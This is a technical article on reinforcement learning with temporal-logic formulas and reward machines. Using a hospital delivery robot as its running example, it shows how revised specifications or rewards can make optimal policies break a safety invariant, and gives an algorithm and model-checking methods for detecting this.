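Gordon's automaton lists everything the agent may do, so her guarantees do not have this gap. In the MIRI interview, Spears describes a verified plan as consisting of "all action sequences that agent A could ever possibly take". Deleting an edge from such a plan removes the behaviour itself. The guarantee therefore depends on the list being complete. If a rover can slide down a slope but no action in its plan represents sliding, a proof about the plan does not rule out a slide into the lander.

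Unlike such a list, a task formula determines only which runs count as successes, so removing traces from it does not remove them from the agent's behaviour. Likewise, deleting the transition for entering the corridor from the hospital robot's reward machine would not stop the robot from going in. Some edits to a reward machine do leave the optimal policies unchanged, but proving this requires comparing expected returns, not sets of sequences.

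## Why a stricter formula can make an agent less safe

A task formula only determines which runs count as successes, so training on it searches for a policy that makes success likely. When a revision turns some successes into failures, a different policy may become the best one, and the new policy may break an invariant that the old one kept.

### The missing premise

The inheritance rule for traces makes this argument tempting:

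1. Every trace that satisfies the new formula satisfies the old one.
2. Every trace that satisfies the old formula satisfies the invariant.
3. The agent is trained to satisfy the new formula.
4. Therefore, the agent keeps the invariant.

The first two premises show only that every trace satisfying the new formula keeps the invariant. The conclusion also requires every trace the agent produces to satisfy the new formula, and training does not guarantee that. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) describes the standard starting point as looking for a policy with the highest probability of satisfying the formula. If that probability is 0.7, even a perfectly trained agent violates the formula on 30% of its runs, and the formula does not restrict what the agent does on those runs.

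The argument does work if some policy satisfies the new formula with probability 1, because every policy that maximises the probability then does the same. More generally, if the highest achievable probability is v, an optimal policy breaks the invariant with probability at most 1 − v. Tightening a formula never raises v and may lower it, which weakens this bound.

### Two routes to the ward

Take a different hospital, where the robot has this formula:

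F (p and F d) and G not-c

At the depot, the robot chooses between a service passage and a ramp. The passage is too narrow to turn round in and has no way into the sterile corridor. In the passage, the robot delivers at step 6 with probability 0.6. With probability 0.2, a trolley slows it down and it delivers at step 9. Otherwise, it gets stuck for good. On the ramp, it delivers at step 3 with probability 0.7 and otherwise slips through a swing door into the sterile corridor.

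Now someone adds a deadline, so that the robot must also deliver by step 6.

| Policy | Satisfies the old formula | Satisfies the new formula | Breaks the invariant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: take the passage | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B: take the ramp | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The best policy under the old formula is A, which never enters the corridor. The new formula makes B the best policy, and B enters the corridor on 30% of runs. Choosing at random between the routes does not improve on B, because a robot that takes the ramp with probability x satisfies the new formula with probability 0.6 + 0.1x, which is highest when x is 1.

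Both formulas entail G not-c, and a trace comparison would correctly show that the edit only removed traces. Adding G not-c as a conjunct changes nothing because the formula already implies it, so the ramp still scores 0.7 and the passage 0.6. A late delivery and a drive through the corridor count equally as failures, so the robot gains by risking a drive through the corridor to avoid a late delivery.

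A stricter formula can also remove the reason to act safely partway through a run. Suppose the ramp is closed and the passage has a side door into the corridor. At step 6, a robot delayed by the trolley can still satisfy the old formula, but only if it does not go through the door. Under the new formula, it has already missed the deadline. Nothing it does can change the result, so going through the door is as good as any other action. An optimal policy for the new formula can therefore break the invariant with any probability from 0 to 0.2, and nobody can tell from the formula which optimal policy training will produce.

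Treating all failures alike is reasonable only if they are equally bad. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld use the example of climbing Mount Everest. They propose maximising the probability of reaching the top and, among the policies that do so, choosing the one with the lowest expected cost on successful climbs. They equate maximising the probability of success with minimising the risk of a fatal accident. But a party that turns back and then runs out of good weather also fails, though its members survive. Their rule for costs would not help the hospital robot even if entering the corridor had a cost, because a robot that takes the ramp enters the corridor only on failed runs, and the rule ignores costs on those runs.

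### Making the invariant a separate requirement

*Safety-Critical Learning of Robot Control with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) includes safety twice in its problem statement. The formula to be maximised has the form "always safe, and complete the task", and a separate condition requires the robot to stay safe during both learning and execution. In the hospital example, only the separate condition rules out the ramp, even though that condition may look redundant.

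*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) lets the designer set a safety threshold, q. The agent maximises its probability of reaching the goal, subject to avoiding the hazard with probability at least q. In one example, an agent can stay or leave, and leaving takes it to the goal or the hazard with equal probability. With q at 0.9, the best policy leaves on 20% of runs and so reaches the hazard on 10%, the most the constraint permits.

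The hospital robot would also violate the invariant as often as the threshold allows. With the threshold q at 0.9, it would take the ramp one time in three, which raises its probability of meeting the deadline from 0.6 to about 0.63. If no revision may break the invariant, the threshold must be 1, and the robot can take only the passage.

Designers can also rank the invariant above the task. In *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent that gives safety priority may abandon its goal if every way of reaching it is unsafe.

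### Why discounted rewards can change the task

So far, the robot has maximised the probability of satisfying a formula. Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead maximise discounted reward, so the formula must first be translated into rewards. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies when such a translation is optimality-preserving, meaning that a policy that is best for the reward is also best for the formula. The translation can use the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. It must work whatever those probabilities are.

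They proved that no such translation to discounted rewards exists, even for a formula as simple as F d. Their proof uses a choice between a fast option that may fail and a slower one that succeeds with probability 1. Suppose the robot can again gamble on a 0.9 chance of delivery at step 1, or wait for a lift that arrives with probability q at each step and then delivers the medicine at once. Waiting succeeds with probability 1 for any q above zero, so it is the better policy for F d.

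With a reward of 1 on delivery, the gamble is still worth 0.9, while the return from waiting depends on the discount factor and on q:

| Discount factor | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 0.917 | 0.503 | 0.091 |
| 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.910 | 0.500 |

Waiting has the higher return in only three of the nine cases. With a discount factor of 0.999, waiting is optimal if the lift comes once in 100 steps on average, but not if it comes once in 1,000. For any discount factor the designer picks, a slow enough lift makes the gamble optimal.

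Alur and colleagues show that letting rewards depend on the entire history does not help either, because a discounted return depends mainly on the first few steps. They also review two translations for general LTL formulas that work once a parameter is large enough, but the required size depends on the unknown probabilities.

The impossibility result covers safety formulas too. Suppose the robot's only reward is a penalty of 1 the first time it enters the corridor, with a discount factor of 0.9. A policy with a 10% risk of entering at step 1 and no risk afterwards has an expected return of −0.1. A policy that always enters at step 50 has a return of −0.9⁴⁹, or about −0.006. Maximizing expected return therefore favors the second policy, even though it always breaks the invariant.

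### Translating formulas to average rewards

Average reward, the mean reward per step over an infinite run, avoids the bias towards early steps because a finite delay does not change the mean. Alur and colleagues give an optimality-preserving average-reward translation for "eventually" and for "always". For F d, the machine gives a reward of 0 at each step until delivery and 1 afterwards. A run has an average of 1 if the robot ever delivers, however late, and 0 otherwise, so the expected average equals the probability of delivery. For G not-c, the machine gives a reward of 1 at each step until the robot enters the corridor and 0 from then on.

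The formula G F d, "deliveries never stop", is harder. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 per delivery. A robot that is certain to deliver at every tenth step receives an average reward of 0.1 per step. A robot that has a 0.9 probability of delivering at every second step forever, and otherwise breaks down immediately, receives an expected average of 0.45. The unreliable robot receives more reward, although the reliable one is more likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only the atomic propositions can avoid this problem in every environment.

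They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could do better. Le and colleagues answered yes in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*. They gave a translation to average-reward machines that works for every LTL formula, in three steps:

1. Form the product of the environment and the formula's automaton.
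2. Find groups of states in which the agent can remain forever while satisfying the formula, and fix one action for each of these states.
3. Pay 1 per step while the agent is in such a group and takes the fixed actions. If it takes any other action there, pay nothing from then on.

The fixed actions prevent the robot from collecting the reward just by being in the right place. Without them, it could collect the reward while idling outside the ward, where it is able to keep delivering forever but does not.

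To do the translation, the designer has to know the states, the actions, the labels and the automaton, but not the probabilities. If the designer also knows which transitions are possible, the reward machine can be as small as the formula's automaton. Otherwise, the reward machine has to record every transition the agent has seen so far, which makes its size exponential.

The machine also needs memory. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. If rewards depend only on the current step, a car that never visits the station earns the same long-run average reward as one that visits once and then drives the same way.

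To find an optimal policy for average reward, their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. It eventually reaches an optimal policy, but they can give no bound on how long this takes.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) maximises the probability of reaching a goal directly, without using rewards. At stage k, its algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ and aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best. With probability 1, every policy it produces after some finite stage is optimal. How soon that happens depends partly on the gap between the best policies and the next best, which is unknown in advance.

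These methods make the agent's behaviour match the formula more closely, but they do not protect an invariant on runs that fail. Given the hospital formula with the deadline, either algorithm would eventually settle on the ramp.

### Discounting inside the formula

LTL objectives are sensitive to tiny changes in transition probabilities, and this rules out any guarantee of a near-optimal policy after a number of samples fixed in advance. Discounted LTL restores such a guarantee by changing what the formulas mean. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, give each trace a score between 0 and 1, using a discount factor λ below 1. Moments are numbered from 0:

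- F d scores λⁿ if the first delivery is at moment n, and 0 if there is none.
- G not-c scores 1 − λᵐ if the first corridor entry is at moment m, and 1 if there is none.
- A conjunction scores the lower of its two parts.

When every operator has the same discount factor λ, a reward machine can produce exactly this score as a discounted sum, and some optimal policy needs only finite memory. When the discount factors differ, an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

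The translation to rewards is then exact, but "never" becomes weaker. With λ at 0.9, a trace that first enters the corridor at moment 50 scores 0.995 on G not-c, almost as much as one that never does.

Suppose the robot's formula is F d and G not-c, and the robot has two deterministic routes. The safe route delivers at moment 20. The other enters the corridor at moment 7 and delivers at moment 9.

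| Route | F d | G not-c | Whole formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0.122 | 1 | 0.122 |
| Through the corridor | 0.387 | 0.522 | 0.387 |

The optimal policy goes through the corridor. In ordinary LTL, the formula entails the invariant and the safe route is certain to satisfy the formula, so an agent that maximised the probability of satisfying it would stay out of the corridor. According to Alur and colleagues, the optimal policy for a formula of this form tries to obey the "always" part for a certain number of steps and then to reach the goal as soon as possible. With λ at 0.9, that number is between 6 and 7.

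### When no optimal policy exists

Another approach keeps the reward separate from the formula. The agent should maximize discounted reward among the policies that satisfy the formula with probability 1. *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows that there may be no best policy among them.

One example has a start state, a reward state and a goal state. From the start, the agent can go to the reward state or to the goal. It earns 1 each time it returns from the reward state to the start. Once in the goal, it stays there and earns nothing more. The constraint is that it must eventually reach the goal.

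An agent that makes k trips to the reward state before going to the goal has a return of

γ (1 − γ²ᵏ) / (1 − γ²)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the return is 0.90 for one trip, 3.09 for five and 4.67 for twenty. It approaches 4.74 but reaches that value only if the agent makes trips forever, which breaks the constraint. Any policy that satisfies the constraint can therefore be improved by adding another trip.

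If no policy is optimal, the statement "every optimal policy keeps the invariant" is true of every invariant, because there are no policies to test. A program therefore has to confirm that an optimal policy exists before it relies on a pass from the optimal-policy check. If none exists, it has to examine policies that come close to the best return. Zeitler and colleagues prove that a program can compute such a policy in polynomial time, however close the return must be. The policy pursues reward for a limited number of steps and then switches to satisfying the constraint.

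In the example from Zeitler and colleagues, the problem comes from the word "eventually", which lets the agent postpone the goal for any length of time. Making a safety invariant a hard constraint does not cause this problem. They cite an earlier proof that, if some policy stays within a given set of safe states with probability 1, then one such policy earns the most reward possible under that constraint, and it needs neither memory nor random choices.

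### Checking what training maximises

Whether a revised formula is safe to train on therefore depends on how the training program uses it. In the hospital with the ramp, the robot's choice changes with the objective, even when the formula stays the same. The discounted rows use a reward of 1 on success and a discount factor of 0.9:

| What the robot maximises | Passage | Ramp | Its choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
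| Probability of satisfying the old formula | 0.8 | 0.7 | passage |
| Discounted reward for the old formula | 0.440 | 0.567 | ramp |
| Probability of satisfying the new formula | 0.6 | 0.7 | ramp |
| Discounted reward for the new formula | 0.354 | 0.567 | ramp |
| Probability of satisfying the new formula, with no corridor entry allowed | 0.6 | excluded | passage |

With discounted reward, the robot already takes the ramp under the old formula, because the ramp is faster. An engineer who checked only the policy with the highest probability of success would approve the old formula and blame the deadline when the robot enters the corridor. To predict what the robot will do, the engineer has to include the actual reward machine, its discount factor and any separate constraints in the check.

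## Checking every optimal policy of a revised reward machine

For an agent that maximises discounted reward, a program can decide exactly whether every optimal policy keeps the invariant. It works out which actions an optimal policy could take and searches for a violation using only those. It therefore does not have to list the optimal policies, of which there may be infinitely many because an agent can mix equally good actions in any proportion.

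### The algorithm

The program needs the MDP, the revised reward machine, the discount factor γ and the invariant's automaton. It then takes five steps:

1. Build the product of the MDP, the machine and the automaton. Each product state x records the robot's place, the machine's state, and whether the automaton is clean or tripped.
2. Compute V(x), the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from x.
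3. For each action a available in x, compute Q(x, a), the expected return from taking a now and acting optimally afterwards.
4. Delete every action for which Q(x, a) is below V(x).
5. Starting from the initial state and using only the remaining actions, search for a tripped state.

The formula for step 3 is

Q(x, a) = expected reward of this step + γ × expected V of the next state

If the search finds no tripped state, every optimal policy keeps the invariant. If it finds one, the path to that state gives a witness trace.

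For step 2, *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) uses a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The program has one unknown V(x) for each state x and finds the smallest values for which V(x) is at least Q(x, a) for every action a. The invariant's automaton doesn't affect rewards, so the program can compute V from the place and the machine state alone, and the automaton is needed only for the search.

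### Why the search covers every optimal policy

Call V(x) − Q(x, a) the loss of action a in state x. A loss is never negative, and step 4 deletes exactly the actions with a positive loss. For any policy,

V(x₀) − expected return = expected value of (loss₀ + γ loss₁ + γ² loss₂ + …)

where x₀ is the initial state and loss₀, loss₁ and so on are the losses of the agent's successive actions. This follows from the definition of Q. On average, each loss equals V of the current state, minus the reward, minus γ times V of the next state. When we add up the discounted losses, the V terms of neighbouring steps cancel, which leaves V(x₀) minus the discounted rewards.

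A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero. A policy is therefore optimal exactly when it has no chance of taking a deleted action. This holds however the policy chooses its actions, including when it uses memory or acts at random.

An optimal policy can thus reach only states that the search also reaches, so if the search finds no violation, no optimal policy can produce one. Conversely, if the search finds a violation, some optimal policy can produce it. One such policy chooses with equal probability among all the remaining actions in each state, so it has a positive chance of following any finite path that the search can follow. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls an optimal policy "maximally supportive" if it takes every optimal action with positive probability, as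 this one does.

A policy can maximise expected return and still take bad actions in states it has no chance of visiting, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The search rightly ignores those states, although an agent that is only nearly optimal might visit them.

### Three possible verdicts

If the search reaches a tripped state, at least one optimal policy can break the invariant, but others may be safe. To check whether any are safe, the program can apply the marking procedure for shields to the actions that remain after step 4. The procedure marks every state from which no choice of those actions is sure to avoid a violation.

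| Does the search reach a tripped state? | Is the initial state marked? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Every optimal policy is safe |
| Yes | No | Safety depends on how the agent breaks ties |
| Yes | Yes | Every optimal policy risks a violation |

If the initial state is unmarked, the agent can always choose a remaining action that leads only to unmarked states, and a policy that does so is optimal and safe. If the initial state is marked, every optimal policy has some chance of reaching a tripped state. If no revision may break the invariant, only the verdict in the top row counts as a pass.

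### Raising the delivery reward from 1 to 10

Suppose an engineer raises the robot's delivery reward from 1 to 10 but leaves the penalty for entering the corridor at 1. The reward machine keeps the same states and transitions, and the same traces reach its success state, so comparing traces shows no difference between the two versions.

In the original hospital, the robot can reach 10 product states and has a choice only at the depot. These are the Q values there, with γ at 0.9:

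| Delivery reward | Service passage | Corridor | Deleted action | States the search reaches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9⁵ × 1 = 0.59 | −1 + 0.9² × 1 = −0.19 | corridor | 7, all clean |
| 10 | 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.90 | −1 + 0.9² × 10 = 7.10 | service passage | 4, of which 3 are tripped |

Every optimal policy is safe under the old reward. Under the new one, the search finds the corridor after one step and returns the witness {p}, {c}. The corridor is also the only action left at the depot, so every optimal policy is certain to break the invariant.

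The two routes are equally good when the delivery reward r satisfies

0.9⁵ r = 0.9² r − 1

so r = 1 / (0.81 − 0.59049), or about 4.56. Any delivery reward below this passes the check and any reward above it fails.

The result also depends on the discount factor. With γ at 0.99, a delivery reward of 10 makes the service route worth 9.51 and the corridor 8.80, so the machine passes. The break-even reward at this γ is about 34.4. If an engineer then lowers γ to 0.9 to speed up training, the robot will take the corridor even though the machine hasn't changed. Only a delivery reward below about 3.07 is safe at every discount factor.

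Hahn and colleagues describe a reward machine with the same kind of fault. Their robot patrols four corner rooms, and an electrical wire hangs across the direct path between two of them. The robot can take a longer route or try to repair the wire, but trying the repair disables the robot with probability 1/5. If the machine gives a reward for each completed round, trying the repair has the higher expected discounted return, because a successful repair shortens later rounds. They remedy this by making endless patrolling a separate requirement that takes priority over the reward.

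### Cost and exact arithmetic

The product has at most as many states as the sizes of the MDP, the machine and the automaton multiplied together, which for the hospital is 9 × 3 × 2 = 54. Solving the linear program takes time polynomial in the size of the product, and the deletions and the search take time proportional to the number of transitions.

Products of moderate size are manageable. The patrol example has 876 product states. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) used the model checker Storm on a model of a climbing video game with 40,960 states and 385,024 transitions. Building the model and computing the highest probability of a collision took 0.4 seconds. Computing that probability is easier than finding optimal returns, so the time is only a rough guide.

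Ties are harder to handle than size. Most solvers compute V by repeated approximation with rounded numbers, so the computed values of two equally good actions can differ slightly. The program then deletes one of the actions, and if that action leads to a violation, the check wrongly reports that every optimal policy is safe.

For example, with a delivery reward of 10 and a corridor charge of 2.1951, both routes are worth exactly 5.9049. The robot can take the corridor with any probability and still be optimal, so safety depends on how ties are broken. But computers normally store numbers in binary, which cannot represent 0.9 or 2.1951 exactly, and rounding may make either route appear better.

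If the probabilities, rewards and discount factor are all fractions, so are the optimal values, and a program can compute and compare them exactly. The alternative is to delete an action only if its loss exceeds the solver's largest possible error. This can keep a slightly suboptimal action and so raise a false alarm, but it never misses a violation.

The end of a task often creates exact ties. In the product that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, the environment keeps running after the machine reaches a terminal state, but every later reward is zero, so all actions are equally good. If the hospital model includes the robot's drive home after delivery, driving home through the corridor incurs no penalty, and the check reports that safety depends on tie-breaking even with a delivery reward of 1. The engineer can fix this by keeping the machine running, with the corridor penalty still applied,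 until the robot is back at the depot.

### Total reward

Some training programs maximise total reward without discounting. Delay then does not reduce the total, so the service route yields r and the corridor route yields r − 1. The service route is better for every delivery reward r, so raising r from 1 to 10 does not change which route is optimal.

But without discounting, an action can have zero loss even if it makes no progress toward the goal. Suppose someone closes the service passage and the robot can either wait at the depot or take the corridor. With a delivery reward of 10 and a penalty of 1, the best total is 9. Waiting for one step gives no reward and leaves the best total at 9, so its loss is zero and step 4 keeps it. But a robot that waits forever gets a total of 0.

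This leads to a wrong verdict. Waiting is safe, so the marking procedure leaves the depot unmarked and the check reports that safety depends on tie-breaking, but any policy that earns 9 must eventually drive through the corridor. The problem does not arise when γ is 0.9, because waiting then reduces the robot's return from 7.10 to 6.39 and step 4 deletes it.

*Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) proves that when the goal is to reach a target, choosing a locally optimal action in every state is not enough, and the strategy must also satisfy a condition on reaching the target. *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers* (2021) likewise finds that avoiding the deleted actions is necessary and sufficient for safety, but only necessary for goals that the agent must achieve infinitely often.

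The search in step 5 remains reliable if the best totals are finite and some policy achieves them. An agent can follow any finite path of zero-loss actions and then switch to an optimal policy, so any violation on such a path can occur under some optimal policy. Only the marking procedure needs replacing, because the program must look for a policy that is safe and also collects the full reward.

### Average reward

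If the robot works around the clock, its designer may prefer to maximise average reward. Suppose the reward machine returns to its initial state after each delivery, and the robot drives back to the depot by either route. With a delivery reward of 1, the robot achieves the best long-run average by using the service passage both ways, which takes 12 steps per delivery and yields an average reward of 1/12 per step.

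Suppose the robot enters the corridor once, on its first trip, and uses the service passage from then on. The penalty of 1 lowers the average reward over the first N steps by at most about 1/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. The policy is therefore still optimal, and it would be even with a thousand early violations or a penalty of a million.

The deletion rule therefore has to change, so that the program deletes an action only if taking it lowers the best long-run average the agent can still achieve. In this hospital no action does, so the search finds the corridor. Always using the service passage is also optimal, so safety depends on how the solver breaks ties. Solvers for average reward usually also compute a relative value for each state, which takes one-off losses of reward into account. A program that deleted actions by those values would delete the corridor and wrongly report that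 every optimal policy is safe.

Recording the violation in the reward machine's state solves the problem. If entering the corridor moves the machine to a state from which it never gives reward again, the best achievable average reward drops from 1/12 to 0. The program then deletes the corridor action, and every optimal policy is safe. Alur and colleagues' average-reward translation of "always" has this kind of memory.

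With a delivery reward of 10, the robot does best by using the corridor in both directions. It then earns 10 − 2 = 8 every 6 steps, an average of 1.33 per step, compared with 0.83 for the service passage. The two routes earn the same average when the delivery reward is 4.

| What the robot maximises | Delivery reward 1 | Delivery reward 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounted reward, γ = 0.9 | every optimal policy is safe | every optimal policy breaks the invariant |
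| Discounted reward, γ = 0.99 | every optimal policy is safe | every optimal policy is safe |
| Total reward, one delivery | every optimal policy is safe | every optimal policy is safe |
| Average reward, no memory of violations | depends on tie-breaking | every optimal policy breaks the invariant |

### Edits that leave the optimal policies unchanged

Multiplying every reward in a reward machine by the same positive number cannot change the verdict, because it multiplies every policy's return by that number and leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If the engineer had raised both the delivery reward and the corridor charge to 10, the service route would still have had the higher return, 5.90 against −1.90.

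Potential-based shaping also preserves the optimal policies. The designer chooses a number Φ for each state, called its potential, and adds

γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. The added terms cancel along a run, so from a given initial state every policy's return changes by the same amount. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem, which Ng and colleagues proved in 1999, and corrects a common account of it. An agent that goes round in a circle may receive positive shaping rewards on individual steps, but it cannot raise its return by looping.

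Suppose someone rewards the robot for getting within one step of the ward, to encourage it. A plain bonus of 4 makes the corridor optimal, because the robot gets the bonus sooner by that route. A potential of 4 in the same two places, and 0 elsewhere, adds 3.6 on arrival and subtracts 4 on the next step, and these cancel after discounting.

| Edit to the original machine | Service route | Corridor route | Optimal route |
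| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.59 | −0.19 | service |
| Delivery reward and corridor charge × 10 | 5.90 | −1.90 | service |
| Bonus of 4 one step from the ward | 3.21 | 3.41 | corridor |
| Potential of 4 one step from the ward | 0.59 | −0.19 | service |
| Charge of 1 for every step | −4.10 | −2.90 | corridor |

The last row shows a common edit, adding the same penalty to every step. Because the hospital run ends at delivery, this penalises the longer route more. People might expect the edit to be harmless because adding the same constant to every reward changes all returns equally in a task that never ends.

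Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states. If a designer instead gives the ward a potential of 10, shaping adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the delivery reward of 1. The robot then receives 10 for a delivery, as it did under the revision that sent it through the corridor.

According to the 1999 theorem, potential-based shaping, combined with positive rescaling and the addition of a constant, is the only edit to the rewards of individual steps that preserves the optimal policies in every environment. In one particular environment, many other edits do. Skalse and colleagues give an exact criterion. An edit preserves the set of optimal policies if and only if there is a function Ψ on states such that

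expected new reward + γ × expected Ψ(next state) ≤ Ψ(state)

for every action, with equality for exactly the actions that were optimal before. Ψ then gives the new optimal values. Raising the delivery reward from 1 to 4, for instance, is neither rescaling nor shaping, but it meets the criterion in the hospital. At the depot, Ψ is 4 × 0.59049 = 2.36, the service passage gives exactly that, and the corridor gives 2.24. Given a candidate Ψ, a program can confirm the criterion in one pass over the actions, without solving the MDP again.

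These results concern agents that maximise reward alone. Many training programs add an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting more randomly, and Skalse and colleagues show that rescaling the rewards changes such an agent's policy. With an entropy weight of 1, the robot would take the corridor on 31% of runs under the original machine, but on about 0.04% if all rewards were multiplied by ten.

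### Different machines with the same behaviour

Research on inferring reward machines from behaviour shows that machines with different structures can produce the same behaviour. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) try to recover a machine without seeing the rewards or the machine's state, using only how the agent's choices depend on its position in the environment and the propositions so far. They call two machines policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies, computed with an entropy bonus, are identical in every situation that can occur there.

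No amount of such observation can distinguish policy-equivalent machines. But Shehab and colleagues prove that observing the policy's choices after histories up to some finite length is enough to recover a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one. That length depends on the number of states in the environment and in the machine.

Many edits to a machine may therefore have no effect on the agent's behavior, while a change to one number may redirect it. Equivalence also depends on the environment. Suppose a revised machine gives a reward of 5 for a "delivery" without medicine. In the hospital, every run starts with a pickup, so the change has no effect. If the robot sometimes started empty, it could earn the reward by driving straight to the ward. An engineer who reuses a machine in another environment therefore has to repeat the check, even if the machine is unchanged.

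### Multi-objective model checking

The optimal-policy check is closely related to multi-objective probabilistic model checking, which studies what one policy can achieve on several objectives at once. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008; first presented in 2007) presents an algorithm that decides whether some policy satisfies several temporal-logic properties, each with at least a given probability. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. It reduces the properties to goals of reaching certain states, then solves a linear program whose unknowns are the expected numbers of times the policy takes each action in each state. A policy that meets all the thresholds may need both memory and randomness.

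They also treat questions about all policies, in a form that closely fits the revision problem. To verify that every policy that satisfies φ with probability at least r₁ also satisfies ψ with probability at least r₂, a program searches for a policy that satisfies φ with probability at least r₁ but ψ with probability less than r₂. If φ is the task, r₁ the highest achievable probability, ψ the invariant and r₂ equal to 1, this is the optimal-policy check for an agent that maximises its probability of satisfying φ.

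In the hospital with the ramp, the program finds no unsafe policy for the old formula, but when the deadline is added, it returns one that uses the ramp.

For rewards, an engineer can use an existing tool in two stages. The first computes the best expected return, V(x₀). The second computes the highest probability of reaching a tripped state among policies whose expected return is at least V(x₀). If that probability is 0, every optimal policy is safe. Otherwise, computing the lowest probability among the same policies distinguishes the two remaining verdicts. This method also avoids the looping problem under total reward, because a policy that waits forever does not meet the threshold.

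PRISM and Storm both support queries of this kind, which optimise one objective subject to bounds on others. A discounted objective becomes a total one if the run ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. Ending runs early makes violations less likely, but it never reduces a positive probability to zero, so the result of the check stays the same.

Rounding is again a risk, because no policy qualifies if the threshold is slightly above V(x₀), and some slightly suboptimal policies also qualify if it is slightly below. A lexicographic query, which optimises objectives in order of priority, needs no threshold. Storm's *Releases* list such a mode from version 1.7.0. The March announcement of version 1.12.0 lists further improvements to multi-objective checking (Storm, 2026).

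### How often anyone runs this check

No published study appears to run this exact check on revised reward machines, although all its components are standard. In *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Gu (2024) observes that reinforcement learning platforms often neglect the correctness of models and reward functions. Gu uses model checking before training, but to find faults in a driving model, such as problems with sensor accuracy and the size of the learning steps.

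The closest established practice is to check a single policy after training. Gross and Spieker build the part of the MDP that a trained neural network can reach, keeping every action it takes with positive probability, and pass the result to Storm. In the climbing game, the collision probability was 0 when they assumed the policy always took its most likely action, but 1 when they included all its actions. That check took 1,313 seconds and applies only to that policy, so a new training run on the same reward machine would need another check.

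*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents EVE, a tool for rational verification of systems with several agents. But the agents' goals in EVE are formulas, not rewards. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (2025) reports that there has been virtually no theoretical work on verifying equilibria in probabilistic settings.

Other researchers design rewards that are safe to maximise from the start. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that any optimal policy for its construction has the highest possible probability of avoiding a violation. *RECREG* (2026) proves a similar result for safety properties that a finite automaton can track. These proofs apply to rewards built in the prescribed way, so changing one of the numbers later may void the guarantee.

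*CriticHack* (2026) describes a test that needs no model of the environment. Before training a robot on a candidate reward, the researchers run the robot's initial policy and score each run with that reward. They flag the reward if runs in which the robot handles the wrong object score higher on average than the runs they compete with. The test takes 120 to 512 runs, while training once takes 5,040. However, it can only score behaviour that the initial policy produces. If the hospital robot's initial policy never entered the corridor, the test would have no corridor runs to score, but the optimal-policy check would still find that route.

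## Near-optimal policies and ways to repair a failed revision

The optimal-policy check describes an agent that has found an exactly optimal policy, and trained agents seldom do. Training stops after a limited number of runs, neural networks only approximate the values they learn, and many algorithms keep some randomness on purpose. To cover such agents, an engineer needs a stronger requirement:

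every policy whose expected return is within ε of the best achievable keeps the invariant.

Suppose the delivery reward in the original hospital is 4, the corridor charge is 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9:

| Route | Calculation | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service | 0.9⁵ × 4 | 2.362 |
| Corridor | −1 + 0.9² × 4 | 2.240 |

This machine passes the optimal-policy check, but with a margin of only 0.122. The margin is the gap between the best possible return and the return of the best deterministic policy that can break the invariant. A robot that always drives through the corridor earns 95% of the best possible return, so an engineer watching only the training rewards might think it had learned the task well.

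For a delivery reward r, the margin is 1 − 0.2195r. It is 0.780 when r is 1 and reaches zero at the break-even reward of about 4.56. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the margin from 0.122 to 1.22, but the returns would also grow tenfold, so the margin would still be about 5% of the best return.

### Computing the margin

In a larger model, a violation may come late in a run or only after an unlikely event. Let D(x) be the least expected return that an agent in product state x must give up to have some chance of a violation. D is 0 in tripped states. In any other state it is the smallest value of

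loss(x, a) + γ × P(y) × D(y)

over all actions a and all next states y from which a violation is still possible. Here loss(x, a) is again V(x) − Q(x, a), and P(y) is the probability that a leads to y. The margin is D at the initial state. At the depot, the corridor action has a loss of 0.122 and leads straight to a tripped state, so D is 0.122.

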